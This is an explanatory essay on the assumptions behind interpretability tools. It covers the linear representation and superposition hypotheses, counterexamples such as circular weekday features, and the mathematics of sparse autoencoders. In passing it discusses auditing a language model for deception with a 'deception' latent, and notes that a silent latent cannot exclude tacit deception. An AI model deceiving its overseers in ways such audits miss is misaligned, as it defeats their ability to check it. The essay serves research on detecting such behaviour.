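# Theoretical assumptions built into shared interpretability tools

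## The tools and the two hypotheses behind them

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks behave by examining what they compute. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Researchers work on this gap with a fairly small set of shared tools, most commonly sparse autoencoders, linear probes and attribution methods. Each tool produces its usual results only if certain assumptions about the network are true.

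Suppose two teams download the same sparse autoencoder, a small network that a third group trained to break a language model's internal numbers down into nameable parts. One team is auditing the model before a release and searches the parts for signs of deception. The other wants to improve the model and searches for a part associated with correct code, so that it can strengthen that part. The teams would probably describe their work in quite different terms, but by using the same autoencoder they have accepted the same assumptions about how the model works.

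Many of the theoretical assumptions built into shared interpretability tools come from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is about how a network stores a concept, and the superposition hypothesis is about how many concepts it can store at once.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, so an activation from the middle of the network is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

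A *direction* is a fixed arrow in the same space. A researcher can measure how far an activation extends along it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, or can add some multiple of it to the activation and let the network continue from the shifted point. A single neuron is a special case, a direction along which only one of the d numbers changes. Labelling neurons one at a time would be the simplest way to interpret a network, and it partly works in some vision models. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models, where a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is why researchers are interested in directions that run at an angle to the neurons.

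Here, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network is said to represent, such as the text being in French or the person under discussion being a woman. Whether features are directions is part of the dispute, so this definition leaves that question open. Researchers in the field often use the word more loosely. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that humans can interpret, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third definition, while admitting that it is slightly circular. They also noted that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

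### The linear representation hypothesis, weak and strong

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The phrase has spread quickly: Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In its weak form the claim covers some concepts, and in its strong form it covers all of them. If the strong form is right, one can write any activation, to a good approximation, as

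h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ

where h(x) is the activation for the input x, each φᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and αᵢ is a number for how strongly that feature is present in x. The directions stay the same from input to input and only the strengths vary. The φᵢ then amount to a complete vocabulary for the layer, and a researcher who had them all could translate any activation into a list of features. On the weak form the same sum may cover only part of the activation, with the rest stored in some other format that the list would leave out.

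A single well-established feature that is not a direction would refute the strong form. Lee and colleagues complain that no such counterexample can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature was never among the "some". They propose replacing the general claim with hypotheses about one model, one layer, one feature and one body of data at a time, which an experiment could contradict. There is good evidence for the weak form, and there are published counterexamples to the strong one.

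### What "linear" can mean

In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the statistician Victor Veitch calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and recalls that he soon stopped asking whether it was true and began asking what it meant. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) had already addressed that question in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, which separated three ideas that researchers had conflated. In the *subspace* sense, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and to the step for every other such pair. In the *measurement* sense, a researcher can read a concept off an activation with a fixed set of weights. For example, the log-odds that the next word will be French rather than English are a weighted sum of the activation's entries. In the *intervention* sense, adding a suitable vector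 changes one concept and leaves others alone, so the output changes from English to French without also changing from male to female.

The formula above expresses a further sense, not on that list, in which features combine by addition. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Elhage and colleagues included this in their definition, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the whole hypothesis as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors.

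A concept may be linear in three distinct senses, in that one can read it by projection, change it by adding a vector, or combine it with others by addition. A small example, modeled on the cat and happy features in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), shows how reading and changing differ. Suppose the network represents "cat" as the vector (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.5, 0.87), which lies 60 degrees away. A text about a happy cat gives the sum, (1.5, 0.87). Projecting this activation onto the cat vector gives 1.5 for "cat" instead of 1, because the happy vector adds 0.5. The weights (1, −0.58) give the correct value of 1, because they are perpendicular to the happy vector. The best vector for reading "cat" therefore points 30 degrees away from the vector one would add to insert it.

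Park and colleagues proved a more general version of this for the last step of a language model, where the network compares a vector for the context with a vector for each possible next word. If a concept has a common direction among the word vectors, that direction gives the weights for reading the concept from the context. Adding the concept's common direction among the context vectors, if it has one, changes the concept. These two directions can differ because training does not fix the angles between concepts. Stretching the space of words and squeezing the space of contexts to compensate changes those angles but leaves every prediction the same. Park and colleagues therefore chose a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. Under that measure, the vector for reading a concept and the vector for changing it become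 the same. They found common directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used them to build both probes and steering vectors. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the theorems hold only for the final layer, and much of the work that cites them studies middle layers.

Even successfully reading a concept from a model's activations is a modest result. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes *separability*, where a flat boundary divides the activations for one value of a concept from those for another, from the stronger condition that changing the value always moves the activation in the same direction. A flat boundary can exist even when these changes move activations in many different directions, in which case no single vector can change the concept.

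In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and show how a single study can shift from one of these claims to another. Their example is the work of Arditi and colleagues on how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between two average activations and used it in two experiments. In one, they added it to activations, so its length mattered. In the other, they removed the component of activations that lay along it, so only its orientation mattered. Both experiments worked, and both counted as evidence for a single "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues object that the two experiments treat the direction as different mathematical objects, while the conclusion is worded as though there were only one. They do not call either experiment invalid.

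The additive sense is itself ambiguous. In a July 2024 research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote that the paper's definition had confused the claim that each feature occupies a single dimension with the claim that features add together and grow by scaling. The second claim could hold for a feature even if the first did not. For example, the days of the week might lie on a circle in a plane, which no single direction captures, but that circle could still add to other features and expand or shrink with intensity. Researchers call such a shape a *manifold*, a curved, low-dimensional set on which the activations for a varying concept lie. Olah thought that addition and scaling mattered far more than one-dimensionality, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features, whereas a failure of addition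 would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a network with a few thousand numbers per activation could represent only a few thousand features, which seems too few for everything a language model can discuss. The *superposition* hypothesis is that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. In a large space the overlap can be slight, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

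The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then −0.5. Suppose a feature has strength 1 when fully active, and we read each feature by measuring the activation along its direction.

| Active features | Reading on A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
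| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A fully, B at half strength | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the scheme works perfectly, provided that something removes the negative readings. Neural networks often do this with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With two features active, each feature's reading is only half its true strength, and if one is weaker than the other, its reading can drop to zero. If all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with none of them.

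No choice of weights removes the error here. In the cat example, a vector perpendicular to "happy" gave "cat" without error. Reading A without error in this plane would require a vector perpendicular to both B and C, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

This arrangement works well only if the features seldom occur together, which is why sparsity matters. Suppose the features are active independently of one another. If each is active half the time, then when one is active, at least one of the other two is also active 75% of the time. If each is active one time in a hundred, this falls to about 2%, and the network can represent three features in two dimensions with only rare mistakes. Many real features do seem to be sparse in this way. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

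"Toy Models of Superposition" tested whether training alone leads a network to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A very small network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were always present, the trained network kept only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's value. A ReLU removes only negative values, so networks in this sparse regime also learned to subtract a constant before applying it. Without the ReLU, superposition never helped. The paper calls it very unclear what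 carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

### What the tools take in and give out

If superposition is real, a researcher cannot find the features by examining individual neurons and needs another way to find their directions. A sparse autoencoder takes activations from one place in a network and converts each into a short list of active *latents* with their strengths. Each latent has a direction, and the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their strengths, approximately reconstructs the activation. The full set of directions is the *dictionary*, which usually has several times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. A latent may or may not match a feature of the network.

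A linear probe is trained on activations that a researcher has labeled (for example, "true statement" or "false statement"). Training produces a set of weights that can be used to predict the labels of new activations.

An attribution method takes an input, the output to be explained, and a division of the input or the network into parts. It assigns each part a score meant to represent its share of responsibility for the output.

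### Working assumptions and beliefs

All three tools return numbers whether or not either hypothesis is true. A sparse autoencoder will produce a list of latents for any activation, and the arithmetic will be correct. The hypotheses matter when someone interprets the numbers. A *working assumption* is a condition that must hold for users' interpretation of a tool's output to be correct.

Suppose a member of the auditing team finds that the latent she has labelled "deception" stays at zero through a thousand conversations, and she reports that the model showed no sign of deceiving anyone. Her conclusion follows only if the network stores deception in a form that this latent's direction would pick up. The inference depends on this condition whether she believes it, doubts it, or has never considered it. The working assumption therefore belongs to the tool together with her reading of its output,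 rather than to her beliefs.

People can therefore use the same numbers while making different assumptions about them. If the other team uses a latent only to sort training examples, and then checks whether the retrained model writes better code, it relies on only weak assumptions about what the latent means.

Working assumptions of this kind are common, and Yao and colleagues find that researchers often leave them unstated. Lee and colleagues sorted the literature by how each paper uses the linear representation hypothesis. By far the longest list, nearly forty papers, was of those that invoke it to justify a linear method. Eleven papers reported supporting examples and six reported counterexamples, with some papers on more than one list. Lee and colleagues do not think that a failure of the hypothesis would invalidate the findings of the nearly forty papers, which would stand as observations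 about particular models and data. But where nobody has tested the hypothesis for the model and layer in question, there is a weaker reason for choosing a linear method and less assurance that a non-linear one would not have found more.

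## How well the two hypotheses are supported

There is good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions. Word-embedding models, which predate transformers and learn only from which words occur near each other, already had directions that matched concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists several that researchers have since found in networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, including directions for the state of an Othello board, for whether a statement is true, and for quantities such as latitude, longitude and year of birth. Barez and colleagues also note that linear probes work across many models and concepts, and that adding a multiple of a single direction can change a model's behavior in the intended way.

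A direction is better supported if researchers can use it both to read a concept and to change it than if they can do only one of these. Even then, Barez and colleagues warn against concluding too much, because a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures in the network involved in refusal, and others could be curved.

There is also a selection effect. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that researchers who test representations by altering them typically alter only linear ones. Such a search would produce many linear findings whether linear representations were nearly universal or merely common. Most published counterexamples come from people who set out to look for something other than linear representations.

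### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to distinguish a single two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to appear together. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active at the same time. For example, a place's location might split into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent, and a dog's breed might split into one part per breed, only one of which is active at once. A circle splits in neither way, because under any rotation, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, and no straight line runs through most of the points. Real activations meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues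 scored how closely each candidate met them.

To find candidates, they grouped latents with similar directions in sparse autoencoders for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. In Mistral, the days and months did. Of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility.

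A circle suits calendar arithmetic because, if the seven days are equally spaced around it, adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. A single direction can't represent this. Along the line from the center through Monday, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. Tilting the line separates these pairs, but no line puts all seven days in calendar order.

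Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points across the disc in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 answered only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems correctly, although it had the circles too, so having a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

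It is less clear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it toward Tuesday, as though the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than two minutes, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

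Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inward along one day's radius rather than around the circle toward the other day. They admit that a concept with only seven values may be unusually likely to look discrete, and they have not yet tested continuous concepts such as color. They also cite a 2026 result by Feucht and colleagues that a model can place a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to compute, which complicates the causal claim for Llama.

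A defender of one-dimensional features could still describe the seven spokes as seven overlapping directions in a plane, only one of which is active at a time, although Gupta and colleagues do not make this argument. The crowding would then be ordinary superposition, but this description leaves out the order of the days, which made the circle useful for arithmetic.

### Which part of the hypothesis a circle refutes

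Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that every representation lies along a line and the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute only the first. After an early version of their paper started an argument over terminology, they added a note that their circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Their revised superposition hypothesis keeps the sparse sum but replaces each feature's direction with a small subspace nearly perpendicular to those of other features.

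This agrees with Chris Olah's view that addition and scaling matter more than one-dimensionality. The weekday circle gives some evidence for both addition and scaling. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of the circle reflects intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone, which is consistent with scaling. The evidence for addition comes from the experiment in which Gupta and colleagues took passages of web text ending in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The surrounding text mostly shifted all seven activations together and left their arrangement intact, as expected if each activation is the sum of a context vector and a weekday vector. Subtracting the shared shift reduced the scatter among activations for the same day from about 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23, so addition accounts for most of the spread but not all of it.

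The circle refutes the one-dimensional form of the strong hypothesis but not the additive form. The claim that every feature has a direction is easy to test, but the revised claim that every feature has some small subspace is harder to contradict, because any finite set of activations fits into a subspace of some size. The revised hypothesis is informative only if the subspaces are small and nearly perpendicular to one another. Engels and colleagues call their evidence for it preliminary and say they do not know why they found so few interpretable examples.

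### A curved count in a production model

A network can also represent a long numerical scale as a curve, not just a small set of values like the seven days of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

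A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. In the terms of the previous section, the count is linear for reading but is not stored along a line. A spiral staircase is similar, because the height of a step gives its number even though the steps do not lie on a vertical line. A researcher who used only the probe might miss the curve and report a "character count direction".

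The curve also affects what the model does. Removing its main dimensions from an early layer seriously worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, where the line was 42 characters long, the researchers replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

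Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would represent the counts poorly, one of which is resolution. If the counts were equally spaced along a ray from the origin, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and transformers handle such a range poorly because they repeatedly normalize the size of their activations. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

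The other reason is that a curve makes the count easier to compare with the line width. If both were one-dimensional, an attention head, the component that compares tokens, could do little more than multiply them. The product keeps growing and has no special value where the two match. With a curve, the head can rotate the count until it lines up with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between the best-matched count and width vectors from about 0.25 to nearly 1, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After the rotation, the similarity peaks when the line is about to run out.

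Near the end of the network, the geometry is simpler. The representations of the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved. A flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary distinguishes line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even within one task, whether a representation is linear depends on the layer and the quantity.

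### Tokens stored by size

Csordás and colleagues offer a counterexample that is harder to explain with a small subspace. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries everything forward in a single vector. Each network had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them. All the networks learned to do this, with 95% to 100% accuracy.

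The smallest networks appear to have stored the tokens by scaling each token's vector according to its position in the sequence. The decimal number 352 similarly holds three digits at different orders of magnitude. All three digits lie along a single direction, so a reader has to subtract the 300 before reading the 5. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because decoding them means peeling off one layer after another.

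They reached this explanation by trying to edit the stored sequence. For the linear hypothesis, they searched for a separate subspace for each position, replaced its contents with those from a different sequence, and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They tried the same with a subspace for each pair of adjacent tokens. For the onion hypothesis, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one, both scaled by a factor learned for that position. The table gives the share of edits that worked, by the number of dimensions in the network's vector.

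| Type of edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At 48 and 64 dimensions, the linear edits fail almost completely. Csordás and colleagues checked that their search could find linear subspaces in other networks of this size, so it is less likely that the method caused the failure. At 512 dimensions and above, both descriptions work, so a successful linear edit does not rule out a different account of the same network.

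These onions are still sums of vectors, but their multipliers give a token's position in the sequence instead of the usual strength of a feature. A tool that treats a multiplier's size as strength would make some tokens look more important than others when they differ only in position.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models. The networks were tiny recurrent ones trained on an artificial task, and the larger ones did learn linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network prefers separate subspaces when it has enough space relative to its task. If so, large language models could still have the problem, because under the superposition hypothesis they are short of space too. But nobody in this literature has shown onion representations in a large language model, so the case refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis mainly as a universal claim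 about neural networks.

### One concept, two directions

The formula also assumes that a feature keeps the same direction across inputs. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in four vision-language models, which map images and captions into a shared space so that a picture of a baseball game lands near a sentence about one. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the image vectors and another on the text vectors. They paired latents that tended to be active on matching images and captions, and measured the angle between the two directions in each pair.

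The more often two latents were active together, the more similar their directions were, but even the best-matched pairs generally did not share the same direction. An image latent and a text latent that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67, and their directions were about 55 degrees apart. For a pair that responded to policemen, the angle was 60 degrees.

The experiment relies on the linear hypothesis, since it assumes that each embedding is a sum of feature directions and takes those directions from sparse autoencoders. Errors in the autoencoders could cause some of the gap, and correlated activity is only a proxy for shared meaning. If the result holds, a defender can keep the hypothesis by saying that "baseball in a picture" and "baseball in a sentence" are two features, each with its own direction. The number of features would then depend on how finely one divides concepts.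 Even so, a user who finds the direction for a dangerous object in text could not rely on it to detect the same object in photographs.

### From some concepts to all

Csordás and colleagues credit the distinction between the weak and strong forms to Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who argued against the strong form in 2024. He thought the evidence for the weak form was good, but objected that researchers had moved from many examples of linear representations to plans that make sense only if every representation is linear. One such plan was to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe, which gives a guarantee only if the list is complete.

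Such a list requires both that everything the network represents has a direction and that every direction stands for something a person can recognize. Smith pointed out that the first does not imply the second. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter to track the repetitions, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might use a direction as a similar counter, and a researcher who labels directions by looking at the texts that activate them might never work out what it was for.

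Smith also argued, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can act on knowledge it does not explicitly represent, which Dennett calls *tacit* representation. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched many continuations and the first move came out better on average. The program must store its choice in some variable, but it may not store a reason for it. Similarly, many animals behave as though they were trying to maximize their reproductive success, but they do so through many separate habits, without representing that goal.

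Smith argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a network had an explicit feature for the rule that knights move in an L shape. It would still need some way to apply the rule, and a second feature for applying the first would itself need to be applied. At some point, the network must have machinery that acts correctly without another explicit feature for how to do so. Barez and colleagues cite Smith for the related possibility that features emerge from the workings of a network's circuits and are not always explicitly represented.

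Several replies to Smith concern what would count as a refutation. One was that the strong form might be true but involve features that humans cannot interpret, and that current methods could not distinguish this case from one in which the strong form is false. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function in the network, but no useful description in terms of directions, would be evidence against it. He cited the circles found by Engels and colleagues as evidence against the one-dimensional version, and conceded that a defender could always avoid refutation by defining "feature" more vaguely. Another reply was that the non-linear blocks in every transformer layer are already such structures. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. The alternative, which he traced to *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that these blocks approximately manipulate directions and that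 anything that does not fit this description behaves like noise. He thought the field should have been more suspicious of that idea.

A more favorable reply gave a reason to expect directions in at least some places. A flat boundary for a yes-or-no decision has one direction perpendicular to it, and keeping concepts in separate subspaces helps a network combine them. The line-breaking model fits this quite well. The count is curved while the model compares it with the width, and the geometry is close to flat where the model decides. Smith believed that experiments should settle the question.

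Smith's argument about tacit knowledge establishes less than it may seem to. AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, and Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The regress argument applies to any network, but it refutes only the claim that every rule has a direction. It is compatible with the view that every variable has a direction and the weights apply the rules. The possibility of tacit knowledge still matters in practice, mostly to users who want guarantees. An auditor who finds a direction for deception has learned something, whether or not other concepts are linear. But the auditor whose "deception" latent stayed at zero would also have to rule out tacit deception.

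### Neurons with several meanings

People usually cite how common mixed neurons are in language models as evidence for superposition. A layer with more features than neurons must contain mixed neurons, but neurons can also mix features for other reasons.

In a layer with two neurons and two features, whose directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron responds equally to both features because they lie at an angle to the neurons. This layer has no superposition, since it has no more features than dimensions and the feature directions are perpendicular, so a researcher can read each feature without error. Such a mixed neuron would be unsurprising in the residual stream, where nothing in the design of a transformer favors the axes of individual neurons. Inside the non-linear blocks, a function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual axes more meaningful.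 A mixed neuron there is better evidence for superposition, but still not proof. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that mixed neurons can arise even when a network has at least as many neurons as features.

The success of sparse autoencoders does not settle the question either. They have recovered millions of latents, many easier to interpret than single neurons, but Barez and colleagues note that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

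Counting features would test superposition more directly, but researchers don't agree on what counts as a feature. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that track the character count, each active over its own range, in a space that needs only about six dimensions. This is superposition if each latent is a feature, because the features then outnumber the dimensions and their directions overlap, but not if the latents together represent one quantity along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions and note that ripples in the curve correspond to what the superposition account calls interference between features.

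The clearest demonstrations of superposition still come from toy networks, where the experimenter decides how many features there are and can check how many the network kept. For large language models, Barez and colleagues treat superposition as only a hypothesis. They consider the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

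## What a sparse autoencoder assumes

The sparse autoencoder follows the two hypotheses more closely than any other shared tool. Its decoder computes the same kind of sum that the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis describes, and its penalty on activity reflects the idea that only a few of a network's many features are present at once.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let h be an activation. The encoder computes the latents' strengths from h, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct h:

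z = g(Wᵀh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

For each latent, W contains a list of weights and b contains a number. The latent's score is the weighted sum of the activation's entries plus that number. The function g sets most of the scores to zero, which gives z, the list of strengths. D contains the latents' directions, c is a constant vector, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Because W and D are separate, the direction used to measure a latent's strength can differ from the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. As the cat and happy example showed, this is necessary when features overlap.

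Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large number of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows with the latents' activity, and λ sets its weight. The most common choice for R(z) is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the strengths. The directions in D have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

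Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, compare three popular variants, which differ mainly in g.

| Variant | What g does to the scores | What keeps the strengths sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative scores to zero | L1 penalty |
| JumpReLU | Sets scores below a learned threshold to zero | Penalty on the number of active latents |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero | The choice of k, with no penalty |

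If four latents have scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.2, ReLU keeps the first three, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.1 keeps the first two, and TopK with k = 1 keeps only the first.

The decoder assumes that features combine by addition, with each latent contributing the same direction whatever else is active. Vision models provide some direct evidence for this. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a network's representation of a picture of an elephant to its representation of a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled its representation of a picture with both. Ten similar examples gave the same result. But a pure sum loses information about which properties belong together. The features of "a blue triangle and a red square" add up to the same vector as those of "a red triangle and a blue square". A network that can tell these apart must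 store the pairing in some other way, and a user who sees latents for blue, red, triangle and square can't recover the pairing from them.

The penalty assumes that few features are present at once, and the L1 version also distorts the strengths of those that are. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with strength 1, and a latent has exactly that feature's direction. If the latent's strength is a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the latent's strength is 0.95 instead of 1. Klindt and colleagues note that statisticians had described this shrinkage in 1996, and that JumpReLU was one of several designs proposed to avoid it. TopK also avoids it, but allows the same number of latents for every token, so a comma gets as many as a politician's surname.

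A latent's strength can't be negative, so the tool assumes that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. This suits a feature such as "the text is in French", but a quantity such as temperature, which can be above or below an average, would need two latents pointing in opposite directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks also stored pairs of unrelated features in opposite directions. A user who finds two opposed latents therefore can't tell from their directions whether they represent two separate features or the two ends of one.

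Finally, the researcher chooses the number of latents before training, though nobody knows how many features a network has. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used 32,768 or 65,536 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. The number of latents limits how many concepts they can stand for, but the limit depends on how people read them. With one latent per concept, ten latents can stand for at most ten concepts. If a pair of latents can also stand for a concept, the limit is 55. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this bound in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They add that having enough combinations doesn't guarantee that any of them picks out the right activations.

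### When sparse coding finds the true features

A sparse autoencoder is a fast approximation to an older method called *sparse coding*. Sparse coding runs a separate search for each activation to find the best short list of feature strengths, whereas an autoencoder computes its list in a single pass. Klindt and colleagues set out the conditions under which sparse coding recovers the features that produced the activations.

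Suppose there are N features, of which at most K are active at once, and the activation is a linear function of them, h = Φz, where Φ is a table with M rows and N columns and M is the number of dimensions. If Φ is known and suitably behaved, a sparse search recovers z with high probability as long as

M > C · K log(N/K)

for some constant C. With C set to 1 and natural logarithms, an activation of 4,096 numbers could carry a million features if no more than about 545 were active at once. With two million features, the limit falls only to about 490. The total number of features therefore matters much less than the number present together, and this is why sparsity is so important to the method. The figures are only rough, because the true constant could change them several times over.

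Nobody knows Φ in practice, so the search has to find the directions as well as the strengths. Klindt and colleagues cite results showing that this is still possible, although the order of the features and the scale of each one can't be recovered. Neither matters much to an interpreter, who has to label the latents anyway. But these results assume that Φ is linear and the features are sparse. They show that sparse coding will find the features if both hypotheses are true in the right form, so they can't serve as evidence that the hypotheses are true.

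Klindt and colleagues support the expectation of linearity by citing a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. Under this theorem, a network trained to classify objects represents the variables behind its data linearly if the data come from a certain kind of process and training reaches the lowest possible loss. But the theorem also assumes that the activation has exactly as many dimensions as there are variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't match sparse coding, which is of interest mainly because features are supposed to outnumber dimensions. No theorem they cite covers every step from data to features in that case, which is the one researchers built sparse autoencoders for.

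A sparse autoencoder whose encoder is one linear layer and a simple cutoff also falls short of the best possible recovery, even where sparse coding would succeed. O'Neill and colleagues proved this in 2025, according to a summary by Klindt and colleagues. Giving the encoder more layers helped. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this shortfall might explain why autoencoders trained on different models don't always find the same features.

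### What region a latent can detect

Hindupur and colleagues ask what set of activations can switch a given latent on. They start from the fact that the encoder's function g replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in some permitted set, an operation called *projection*. For ReLU, the permitted lists are those with no negative entries, and the nearest one to (0.9, 0.3, 0.05, −0.2) is (0.9, 0.3, 0.05, 0). For TopK, a permitted list must also have at most k entries above zero. JumpReLU combines two projections, one of them onto the corners of a cube.

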